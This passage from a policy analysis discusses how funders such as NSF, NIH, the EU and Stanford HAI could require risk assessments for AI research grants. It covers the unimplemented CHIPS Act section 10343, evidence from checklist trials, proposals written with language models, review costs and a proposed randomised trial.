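A funder can use a good written assessment to decide which projects to stop. The 2017 framework required a careful comparison of risks and benefits, but it was applied to only three proposals and the result was only advice. In 2025 NIH's specialists judged which projects were dangerous, but NIH paused the others too. The 2025 policy was far more effective at stopping research because NIH could withhold money, but less accurate because NIH ignored the assessments.

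The 2026 policy could combine the two. If the board recommends a project and an agency funds it, the plan for reducing its risks becomes a condition of the grant. The local committee must check at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan, and the agency must approve any change to it. A scientist who realises that the work may have become dangerous must stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours. But the local committee consists largely of experts chosen by the institution that receives the grant. These members must have no conflict of interest in the project, but they may hesitate to report a colleague when the penalty could fall on their whole university.

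Funding conditions also give the government little control over people who don't need its money. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* warns that some federal oversight may not cover privately funded research. Under the 2026 policy, universities that could host risky research with federal money must also report risky projects that others fund. A company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. It must still obey the security laws if it uses a listed pathogen, but otherwise it can decline to write a risk assessment without losing a grant.

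## What do funders of AI research now ask about risk?

In August 2022 Congress told NSF, in section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act, to have applicants consider the possible harms of their research as well as its benefits. NSF had two years to carry this out, but more than four years after the law passed, its general grant rules still contain no such requirement.

### What Congress asked for

The law, codified as *Research ethics*, gave NSF's director until 9 August 2024 to revise the instructions for applicants so that, where applicable, "ethical and societal considerations are to be included as part of a proposal." Applicants could describe readily foreseeable risks to society, including how their research might enable a product that caused serious harm, deliberately or by accident. They could also propose ways to reduce those risks, along with implementation plans and potential partners.

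Congress allowed applicants to say very little. They "may include" all this "as appropriate", or they can assert that they see no foreseeable risks. The forum group could have complied with one sentence saying that it foresaw no harm. The director must evaluate what applicants write, but it affects the decision only "as deemed necessary by the Director". Applicants don't have to report later on whether they carried out their plans.

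Some of this latitude is sensible. Most astronomers have nothing useful to write about misuse, and NeurIPS had already shown the problems with making theorists speculate. An explicit denial is also more useful than silence, because somebody can later compare it with what the group knew at the time.

Supporters of the section disagreed about how demanding it was. In *Making the Most of the “Ethical and Societal Considerations”* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023), David Guston argued that Congress had never before asked NSF to consider such questions in everything it funds. He contrasted the section with the broader impacts criterion, which the philosopher Adam Briggle had criticised for treating all impacts as positive even though innovation also leaves some people worse off. Guston thought risks would now have to count in funding decisions, but when he quoted that part of the law, he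 omitted the words that leave this to the director.

Guston hoped for a requirement that would affect which projects got money, but Haley Stevens, a member of Congress who worked on the Act, mostly hoped that researchers would change their own minds. In *CHIPS and Science Opens a Door for Society*, she said she wanted to help scientists think about the consequences of their work, turn to ethicists where they lacked the knowledge, and pursue new directions if they chose. She called this consistent with "scientific self-governance".

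Guston recalls that NSF imposed a stricter requirement in the mid-2000s, when it made a new synthetic biology centre add a societal component, which the original proposal lacked, as a condition of funding. He does not report whether this changed the centre's biological research. Negotiating with one large centre is also much easier than negotiating with tens of thousands of applicants.

### A consultation that started when the rule was due

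NSF asked the public for advice in August 2024, the month the new instructions were legally due. The *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* contained seven questions, including how to identify risks, how to get research teams to consider them when designing a project, and how to change the proposal instructions and merit review. NSF accepted answers until 13 December, four months after that deadline, and said it would use them "at its discretion".

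The answers differed on who should judge the risks. FASEB, the federation of biology societies, pointed out that NSF picks reviewers for their knowledge of a scientific field, so they may not be able to assess ethics or security. It wanted a uniform process outside merit review (Seger 2024, *FASEB Responds to RFI on Implementing CHIPS and Science Act*). In its letter to the same consultation, Stanford HAI described its own version of such a process.

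The American Educational Research Association (AERA, 2024) preferred that NSF use merit review to deal with ethical, societal and safety questions. It recommended that NSF tell applicants in its calls for proposals to address these questions. It also recommended that NSF train reviewers across the agency and put people with the right expertise on its panels.

The evidence on reviewers favours FASEB's position. NSF's panels already struggle to assess broader impacts, and two NeurIPS committees flagged largely different papers. A separate review after selection, like Stanford's, also makes it safer for researchers to be candid. But AERA was right about timing, because researchers read a call for proposals while they are still designing the project, and a separate panel sees the design only afterwards. NSF could do both by asking about risks in the call and sending the answers to specialists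 after choosing which projects it wants to fund.

Specialist review would be expensive at NSF's scale. NSF gets more than 43,000 proposals a year, according to *Comments of the American Institute of Biological Sciences* (2026). If two people read each one, as at Stanford, that would be about 86,000 readings. If NSF sent out only the proposals it wanted to fund, and these were a quarter of the total, it would need about 21,500. If staff could set aside nine in ten of those as harmless, it would need about 2,150. The law seems to allow this narrower review, since Congress asked only that the considerations be taken into account before NSF makes the award.

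The extra work for applicants would be modest. NSF estimates that a proposal takes 120 hours on average, so a two-hour risk statement would add less than 2%. But AIBS considers 120 hours too low, and universities object more to the total paperwork than to any one form. AIBS cites a 2018 survey in which lead researchers estimated that administrative and related requirements took up 44% of their federally funded research time. It also cites a count of 270 new or significantly changed federal research requirements between 1991 and 2024, many of which presumably seemed modest individually.

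### What became of the requirement

NSF has since marked the consultation notice as archived. Agencies routinely do this with old notices, so it proves little, and the grant rules are much better evidence.

The current edition of NSF's proposal guide took effect in May 2024. Chapter II, which sets out what every full proposal must contain, has no section on risks to society. Applicants have to explain what they want to do, why, how, how they will know whether they succeeded, and "what benefits could accrue". The cover sheet has boxes for human subjects, live vertebrates, historic places and dual-use life sciences, but none for AI. A university that wants NSF to pay for a building on a flood plain must certify that it has flood insurance, but it doesn't have to consider what an AI model trained there might do.

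None of the 16 changes NSF made to the guide in December 2025 added the requirement in section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act, though several implemented neighbouring sections on Confucius Institutes, foreign money and research security training. The NSF notice that followed in January 2026 concerned only publications and data.

NSF had also been preparing a new edition of the whole guide. It published a draft on 12 December 2024, a day before the consultation closed, so the draft can't have reflected all the answers. *Response for Comment Request* (2025), by COGR, an association of more than 220 research universities and affiliated institutions, does not mention a new requirement on ethical or societal risks. This is only indirect evidence that the draft had no such requirement, but COGR commented on the rules for putting NSF's logo on equipment and on whether "rate" should be plural,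 so it would probably have noticed a new section in every proposal.

NSF shelved that draft in 2025 because the White House budget office was about to rewrite the grant rules for all agencies. In June 2026, NSF published another draft, called Guidance on Financial Assistance. NSF listed changes mandated by statute among the reasons for the revision, but it based the text on the December 2024 draft, according to a presentation by NSF (2026), and the gap seems to remain. AIBS notes that NSF reported no significant changes to the part on merit review, which keeps the same two criteria.

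*NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) also lists no requirement to discuss risks to society, though it covers changes to publishing, research security, scientific integrity and the termination of grants. The closest thing to such a requirement is a screen for dangerous gain-of-function research, which replaces the old dual-use policy. The University of Michigan (2026) describes the screen as focused on infectious agents and toxins, so a team building software that finds security holes in hospital networks would have nothing to screen for.

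NSF received more than 3,200 comments and published a second version in October. Knott (2026), in *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules*, reports that the agency dropped plans to make grants easier to cancel and to restrict spending on publication costs. It will reconsider such changes once the budget office has finished its own rule. McKenzie (2026), in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*, reports that research organisations were still objecting in early December, but to limits on working with foreign partners.

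The second version also sets out when NSF may replace a project's lead scientist, cut the budget or stop the work. The factors FASEB mentions include findings of harassment, the safety of personnel and the continuity of the research. FASEB does not list harm to people outside the project, although NSF may weigh other factors.

There is no evidence that NSF has ever applied section 10343 as a general requirement. Some applicants have surely written about risk, because individual programmes can set extra criteria and NSF has run some that specifically fund research on ethics and responsible design. The new rules are not yet final, and NSF could still add to them. It planned to issue them in the first half or middle of the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October.

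NSF's deadline passed five months before the change of government, so the upheaval at the agency since 2025 may explain part of the delay but not the missed deadline. NSF did not ask anyone how to proceed until its two years had run out. Researchers never had the chance to respond with boilerplate, because the funder ignored the rule. This differs from the pattern Meyer and Rowan described, in which organisations adopt a rule and carry on as before.

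NSF's current plans make a risk requirement less likely. Stone wants NSF to award more grants quickly, based on applications of only a few pages. He writes that when NSF directs research, it will "specify the objective, never the method scientists must use to achieve it", but a risk requirement that worked would sometimes lead scientists to change their methods. However, Stone also plans to pay some researchers as they reach agreed technical milestones, and NSF could make a safety test one of those milestones.

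### A plan for sharing

NSF does make applicants plan what they will release, but it assumes that they will share it. Since January 2026, it has expected researchers to "publicly share" software and other supporting materials as well as data. Model weights would presumably count. COGR asked NSF to delete the word "publicly", partly because the requirement would create new obligations for software, but NSF kept it.

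As with data, researchers have to request any exception in the plan they submit with the proposal. But the forum group might not discover until the eighth month that its model repeats real posts. It would then have to change its plan, and would need NSF's written approval first if the change altered the project's objectives or scope. NSF's examples of grounds for an exception are privacy, the validity of results, the integrity of collections and the legitimate interests of investigators. They don't include misuse by strangers, but the list isn't exhaustive.

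The data plan could still be a good place to ask about risk. Every applicant already completes one, reviewers consider it, and it covers the release of data, the step that is hardest to reverse. NSF would only need to ask who the release could harm and what the group would do if it found a problem later.

### How NSF compares with funders that ask

UIDP's *Contemporary Concerns* (October 2024) observed that funding agencies around the world were bringing ethics into their reviews. The EU and Stanford HAI do this in different ways. The table compares their requirements for AI projects with NSF's current rules and with what section 10343 would have required had NSF applied it as written.

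| | Risks | Mitigations | Release | Later reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF now | Only for some kinds of research, such as dual-use biology | No general question | A data plan that assumes sharing | Technical progress, spending and broader impacts |
| Section 10343 | Yes, or an assertion that none are apparent | As appropriate | Not mentioned | No duty on applicants |
| EU | A detailed assessment, where relevant | A plan, where relevant | Covered as part of deployment | If experts make it a condition, or order a check |
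| Stanford HAI | Yes | Yes, as design decisions | No separate part of the statement | A final report, with no mention of ethics commitments in the call |

Section 10343 would have brought NSF much closer to Stanford in the first two columns of the table, but no closer in the last. Even if NSF had met its deadline, the forum group would not have had to report whether it kept its promises. Only the EU has a routine procedure for making such a promise an obligation to the funder, and it now uses that procedure for fewer than one project in ten.

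The release column contains little, even though a single upload can be irreversible in this field. Applicants to Stanford can describe a plan for restricting access, and panellists can ask for one, but someone has to think of it. NSF requires a plan from every applicant, but its presumption is in favour of sharing.

### The work that grants reach

Companies pay for most frontier AI development, so even an excellent grant requirement would not cover the most capable models. State laws apply to their developers instead. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will impose similar duties in January 2027. These laws come closer to requiring safety documentation than anything in NSF's general rules. They apply based on what a company builds and how large it is, whether or not it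 takes public money, so they don't cover a university group with a modest grant.

Some of the work that such groups do is itself risky. The forum project would produce an open model, one whose weights anybody can download. It would be far weaker than a leading company's model, but it would contain medical details that the company's model might not, and no company would monitor how people used it.

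Grants can also pay for capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. Suppose a team writes 200 realistic tasks to see whether models can break into computer networks. The results would help defenders prepare, but they would also help an attacker choose a model. If the team published the tasks with worked solutions, somebody could use them to train a model to attack more effectively. The team might publish the scores and share the tasks only with people who need them. Under NSF's rules, it would have to request an exception at the start to restrict access to the tasks.

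The same problem is more acute in studies of misuse, because researchers often have to build an attack to prove that it works. If a group found a cheap way to remove the safeguards from open models, it could warn the developers before publishing, or leave out the details that make the method easy to copy. But developers can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, so a warning may do less good than it would for ordinary software. An applicant who had to write about this in advance could at least agree with the funder on who would decide what to publish.

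Scientific agents, AI systems that plan and carry out research tasks, are harder to assess at the proposal stage. Stone wants NSF to use AI to speed up discovery, so the agency will probably fund more of these systems. A chemist may build an agent to design better battery materials, and a later user may ask it for something toxic. The gain-of-function screen wouldn't cover this, because the project involves no infectious agent or biological toxin. The chemist also can't anticipate every request users might make. A useful risk statement would list the instruments and suppliers the agent could reach without a person's approval, since the chemist decides that while building it.

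## What could safety documentation for AI grants achieve?

If a funder wanted to change the research by asking the chemist and the forum group about risks like these, it would have to decide when to ask, which projects to cover, what to ask and who should read the answers. It would also have to decide who pays for safeguards and what happens after it has paid the grant. No funder has tested the options against one another. Most of the evidence comes from conferences, journals and factories.

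### Before the funder pays

Asking safety questions in the call for proposals and reviewing the answers after merit review would suit other funders as well as NSF. Asking that early could even affect which projects researchers choose, though the evidence is only suggestive. A few researchers at Stanford described real changes to their plans, but nobody has compared what groups do when asked early with what others do when asked late.

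Most projects don't need a full review. The funder could limit it to those that would release a model or a sensitive dataset, scrape personal data, test dangerous capabilities, build attacks, or let an AI system act outside the laboratory without a person's approval. Other applicants would answer "none of these" and give a one-sentence reason. This would give reviewers more time for the risky projects, though it wouldn't change any project by itself. As in biology, some researchers will fail to identify their own work as risky, so staff should check a random sample of the "none" answers. If 5% of those answers are wrong, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong answer. Nobody seems to have measured how many risky AI projects a list like this would miss.

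Specific questions should at least produce better descriptions, which is a framing change. A randomised trial suggests they do little more unless somebody checks the answers. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, randomised 1,689 manuscripts on animal research submitted to the journal PLOS ONE. For half of them, the journal asked the scientists to complete a checklist showing where the manuscript covered each item in a set of reporting guidelines. Staff sent a reminder to those who ignored the request, but never compared the checklists with the manuscripts.

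None of the accepted papers in either group followed the guidelines in full, and only one of the 38 items improved. In the checklist group, 74% of papers gave the required details of how the animals were kept, compared with 52% in the other group. The trial is the best evidence on any of these choices because the checklist was assigned at random. It measured what authors reported, not how they ran their experiments, but reporting should be easier to change than conduct. Hair and colleagues also cite studies of ten Nature journals, where reporting improved more than at comparable journals after a checklist became compulsory at the first revision. By then, authors presumably had more to lose by ignoring an editor.

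The questions also need to cover risks that two committees could each leave to the other. Stanford University tells applicants to leave out anything an IRB would handle, including the privacy of research participants. Bernstein and colleagues report that applicants had been confusing the two reviews, and that 14 of the first 35 seed statements raised IRB matters. But the forum group could read the instruction as permission to leave the patients' names out of its statement, even though an IRB might well decline to review the project. A funder could tell applicants to omit a risk only if an IRB has agreed to review it.

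Qualified reviewers can turn a vague safeguard into a specific one, so they should make changes to procedures and methods more likely. The evidence for this is moderate. Stanford's panellists often spotted risks that applicants had missed but seldom suggested a remedy, and conference reviewers tend to disagree about which papers to flag. Stanford HAI suggested that NSF add one or two people with the right expertise to existing merit-review panels, which may take less time than creating a separate process. However, applicants might hide risks if admitting them could hurt their ranking. The extra reviewers could avoid this by sharing their comments only after the panel has ranked the proposals.

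### After the funder pays

Safeguards that change a project's methods usually take the most work, so a budget for safeguards should especially encourage those changes. An applicant could request money for an outside test, a privacy specialist's time or secure hosting for a model's weights. There is almost no direct evidence that such funding works. Britain's research councils let applicants request money for impact activities, but nobody measured what difference it made. A separate budget line would at least let the funder see whether the grantee spent the money.

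Writing a safeguard into the grant agreement should make researchers less likely to drop it once they have the grant, the way some conference authors dropped concessions after a rejection. It affects whether researchers make the changes to procedures and methods they promised, but probably not which changes they think of. The EU routinely writes such commitments into its grant contracts, but hasn't published whether researchers keep them. Research plans change, so the agreement should also let a group replace a safeguard that doesn't work. IRBs already require researchers to amend their protocol if the design of a study changes.

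Later reporting serves the same purpose, but the evidence that it works is weak. NSF-funded researchers reported doing most of the activities they had promised, but nobody outside the projects checked. A funder would learn more by asking for the test result or the release agreement than by asking whether the group complied.

Consequences can reach the top of the scale, because a funder can stop a project by withholding money. The pauses in biology are strong evidence that this works. There is much less evidence that the threat of losing money makes research safer when it continues, and most of it comes from pollution control. The funder should be careful about what it punishes. If the forum group reports in month eight that its model repeats real posts and the funder cancels the grant, other groups will learn not to report such problems. It would be better to block the release of the weights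 until the group fixes the problem, and to deny future grants only to researchers who hide a result.

### A weak answer and a strong one

If the forum group wanted to finish quickly, it might answer a question about privacy like this:

> We take privacy extremely seriously. Our data come from public forums, and we will follow best practice in removing sensitive information before training. We will release the model responsibly and in line with university policy.

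A reviewer could check that the forums are public and that the university has a policy. They would struggle to show that the group had broken its other promises, because the group hasn't defined "sensitive" or "responsibly".

A better answer might be:

> Many posts mention a diagnosis, an employer or a home town. Our model could repeat a post closely enough for a neighbour to recognise the patient. Before training, we will delete user names and replace towns and employers with general terms. By month eight, we will give the model the opening words of 10,000 randomly chosen training posts and count how often it reproduces the rest of the post word for word. If it reproduces any, we will retrain it or keep the weights private. Otherwise we will share the weights only with researchers who agree not to pass them on. Our data manager has 60 paid hours for this work. The test will not catch a model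 that reveals the same facts in different words.

| Promise | What a reviewer could check | When |
|---|---|---|
| 60 paid hours for the data manager | Whether the hours are in the budget and the data manager knows about the plan | Before the award |
| Names, towns and employers removed | A random sample of the cleaned posts, for details the software missed | Before training |
| A test on 10,000 posts | The code and results, with a repeat on a few hundred posts | Month eight |
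| Restricted access | Whether a stranger can download the weights | After release |

The first answer would be a framing change at most. The second commits the group to changes in both its methods and its procedures.

Even a perfect test result would leave some risk. If the model completed none of the 10,000 posts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as three in 10,000. At that rate, a model trained on three million posts might repeat about 900 of them. A good reviewer would point this out and perhaps ask for a larger test, but could do so only because the group had given a number.

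### When a machine writes the statement

A language model could write either answer in seconds, including the plan for the test. Many grant applicants already use these tools. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied about 5,700 confidential proposals that two large US universities sent to NSF and NIH, and about 131,000 publicly released awards from those agencies. The projects had start dates between 2021 and 2025.

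To estimate AI use, the team had a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT, and recorded how the wording changed. It then looked for the same changes in later abstracts. Signs of AI use rose sharply from 2023. Later abstracts fell into two clusters, one with almost no sign of AI and another in which AI seemed to have altered roughly 10–15% of the sentences.

Abstracts with more signs of AI use were closer to what the same agency had funded the year before. Style probably doesn't fully explain this, because having a model rewrite the old abstracts barely changed how distinctive they were. At NIH, a proposal at the 75th percentile of AI use was about four percentage points more likely to win funding than one at the 25th. Qian and colleagues found no significant link between AI use and funding at NSF.

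They compared each researcher's proposals with that same researcher's others, so the NIH result doesn't simply reflect better scientists using more AI. But scientists may use AI more for conventional projects, which NIH may be more willing to fund anyway. Qian suggests in Northwestern's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* that reviewers may reward incremental, practical projects and that AI helps applicants fit that template, but calls this speculation. The funding result also comes from only two universities, and they did not examine risk statements. If those also become less distinctive, applicants will increasingly repeat the risks that earlier applicants described, and may miss what is unusual about their own project.

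A tailored paragraph used to be some evidence that a group had thought about its data, because a group that had done so could write one more easily than a group that hadn't. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured the value of such a signal on Freelancer.com, where people apply for short programming jobs. Before AI writing tools spread, an application that was one standard deviation more tailored improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs where applicants asked for between $30 and $250. Tailoring reflected effort and helped predict who would complete the job.

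After the tools spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted success. Among applications written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones tended to take less effort. Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which employers could learn nothing about ability from written applications. In that market, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

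*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that the correlation between tailored cover letters and callbacks fell by 52% after an AI writing tool became available, and that employers relied more on work histories. Grant reviewers might similarly start to trust famous laboratories, which would be unfair to new researchers. A record of whether researchers kept their safety commitments would be a better guide, if funders collected one.

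AI can now draft a polished, specific risk statement, so a funder can no longer treat one as a sign of care. But a promise to run a specific test is still useful, because running the test takes work and the promise binds the group no matter who drafted it. AI may also help a group notice a risk it had overlooked.

NeurIPS (2026) restricts AI writing in its position paper track. Authors may use AI in the research, but they must substantially write the paper themselves, use AI on the text only for copy-editing and similar changes, and attest that they have complied. A funder would find such an attestation hard to verify, and people can write boilerplate without AI.

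### Asking researchers in person

Reviewers can learn more by talking to the researchers. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has taken a step in this direction. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them, and that people who produce such papers probably couldn't explain the results or answer questions about them.

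STOC 2027 requires a 20- to 30-minute video with each paper. Under its *Author Video Instructions*, a human author must appear and give the talk, though AI can help with the slides. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

STOC calls its new rules experiments and won't announce its decisions until February 2027, so nobody knows yet how well the videos work. The rules didn't stop submissions from rising. STOC lists 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years, though there might have been even more without the rules.

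An author can read out an AI-written script more easily in a video than in a live conversation. Two reviewers could hold a 20-minute call with the forum group and ask what it would do if the model failed its test a week before a paper deadline, or who has the authority to stop the release. A lead scientist who had never read the statement would probably struggle to answer. Researchers might use AI to prepare for the call, but they would still have to think about the risks.

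Live questioning favours confident speakers and people fluent in the reviewers' language. It also tests what researchers understand, which may differ from what they will do. The funder could leave the calls unscored and use them to settle the wording of commitments.

### Objections

A funder can ask mostly about things the researchers control. Many researchers argue that they can't foresee how others will use their work, and Prunkl and colleagues agree that such predictions are notoriously difficult, particularly for basic research, and even for social scientists who specialise in making them. The forum group, for example, can't predict who will misuse its model, but it knows what the posts contain and decides who gets the weights. For the chemist's agent, a duty to report new dangers during the project would be more useful than a longer forecast at the start.

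Risk statements could also help people who want to cause harm. A public statement explaining how cheaply a team could remove the safeguards from open models might be as useful to an attacker as the paper. Keeping every statement secret would avoid this but also exclude the kind of outside critics who made environmental impact statements more effective. A funder could publish the main risks and safeguards and keep technical details in a confidential annex.

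Safeguards would take up a larger share of small teams' budgets. A safeguard that takes 40 hours at $60 an hour costs $2,400, which is 3.2% of a $75,000 grant but only 0.24% of a $1 million grant. Extra money for safeguards would solve much of this problem, provided the funder didn't take it out of the research budget. Shared software for removing personal details would also help.

Some researchers would take their projects to funders that don't require safety documentation. Suppose review raises the share of risky projects that make a real change from 17% to 30%, a gain of 13 among 100 projects. If ten groups leave and do what they would have done without review, the gain falls to about 12. Departures would therefore reduce the benefit but not cancel it, unless the groups that leave have the most dangerous projects or move somewhere with less oversight than before. Both are plausible, since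 groups with the most to explain have the strongest reason to leave. If funders agreed on common questions, researchers would gain less by switching.

The risk of false assurance is harder to remove. A hospital might trust the forum model more because a funder had reviewed it, even though the reviewers had checked only privacy, not the accuracy of its medical claims. Prunkl and colleagues describe a paper published in 2015 at SIGCOMM, a computer networking conference. The researchers had studied internet censorship through the browsers of thousands of people without their knowledge or consent, and the programme committee put a statement at the top of the paper that flagged the ethical controversy. A funder could similarly publish what its reviewers had checked, what they hadn't, and which risks remained, although some readers would still notice only that the project had passed.

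### What it would cost to review 100 grants

Suppose a funder reviews all 100 projects it has chosen. Two readers spend two hours on each statement. At the rate for Stanford's seed grants, 29 projects need one further round, which takes four hours. The times and all the figures for later checks are assumptions.

| Task | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | 100 × 2 × 2 | 400 |
| Further rounds | 29 × 4 | 116 |
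| **Total for the review** | | **516** |
| Reading a report after a year | 100 × 1 | 100 |
| Closer checks on ten projects | 10 × 8 | 80 |
| **Total with follow-up** | | **696** |

The review alone would take a little over a quarter of one person's working year. At $100 an hour it would cost $51,600, or 0.7% of the total grant money if each grant were worth $75,000. Larger projects would probably need more time. If all 100 needed another round, as Stanford's six large projects did, the review would take 800 hours.

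Applicants could easily spend more time on impact statements than the reviewers. If 400 groups each spent two hours on a statement, the total would be 800 hours. The funder could reduce this to 200 hours by publishing the questions in the call but collecting answers only from the 100 groups it selected. The other applicants would still see the questions while designing their projects.

Carrying out the safeguards would probably take the most time. If 30 groups each spent 40 hours on a change, the total would be 1,200 hours.

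### How a funder could find out whether it works

A funder could test the safety review by randomly choosing which projects receive it. After merit review, every selected group would write the same kind of statement. Staff would first remove any project that seemed too dangerous to fund without a safety review, so the trial would not measure the review's effect on the most dangerous research. The funder would then pay half of the remaining groups immediately. The other half would go through the safety review, agree to written commitments and have those commitments checked during the year.

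A year later, two coders would independently compare each proposal with the project's code, data records, tests and release terms. They would use the five-level scale to classify any change that affected the risk, and a third coder would settle disagreements. A change in procedures, methods or the choice of project would count as substantive. Coders should also record which safeguards were in place, because a group with a good plan from the start might have nothing to change.

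The coders mustn't know which projects were reviewed, which is difficult because the review itself produces documents. Staff would have to collect the same kinds of files from both groups and remove any mention of the review, as Hair and colleagues removed the completed checklists from the papers in their trial. The main outcome should also be one that projects can achieve, because the main outcome in that trial was full compliance with the guidelines, and no paper in either group fully complied.

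If 17% of projects with a statement alone made a substantive change, the funder would need about 166 grants in each group to detect a rise to 30% among projects that also had a review. About 28 projects would change in the first group and 50 in the second. This assumes an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size and a 5% chance of a false positive.

The 17% is a placeholder. It comes from ethics-flagged conference papers that were rejected or withdrawn, which Nishi and colleagues traced. Grant holders might change their plans more often than those researchers, who had already finished most of their work. But the rate could also be lower for groups that only wrote a statement, because nobody would question them, whereas a reviewer had raised a concern about each of the papers. The number of grants required depends heavily on the true rate and on the size of the improvement.

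| Substantive change with a statement alone | With review and follow-up | Grants needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 94 |
| 17% | 30% | 166 |
| 40% | 53% | 230 |
| 17% | 23.5% | 599 |

A pilot with 40 grants could estimate the first figure to within about 12 percentage points. It would also show how often coders make mistakes, which could matter just as much. If coders missed a fifth of the real changes and recorded a change in one of every 20 unchanged projects, the trial would need about 288 grants per group instead of 166.

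Stanford's seed programme makes about 25 awards a year, so it would need more than 13 years to supply the trial's 332 grants. NSF could supply them in one year with about 3% of its awards, if it funds a quarter of the proposals it receives. Several smaller funders could also run the trial together, which would show whether the results depended on one unusually good panel.

Most funders currently review no projects in this way, though some people will still object to a trial that leaves half of them without a review. Hair and colleagues couldn't find an institutional ethics committee that considered their trial part of its job, so they asked the BMJ's. Most of its members thought it ethical to randomise how the journal handled papers without telling the authors. A funder should probably be more open, since it would be asking for binding commitments. It could tell all applicants that its procedures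 vary and that it will examine their projects after a year. This might make the groups without a review more careful, and the trial would then underestimate the benefit of review.

Since both groups write a statement, the trial couldn't show whether writing one has any effect. Testing that would require a third group of another 166 grants without statements. The trial would also miss researchers who chose a safer project, or decided not to apply, after reading the questions. To measure that, the funder would have to include the questions in only some calls for proposals, chosen at random, and compare what researchers proposed.
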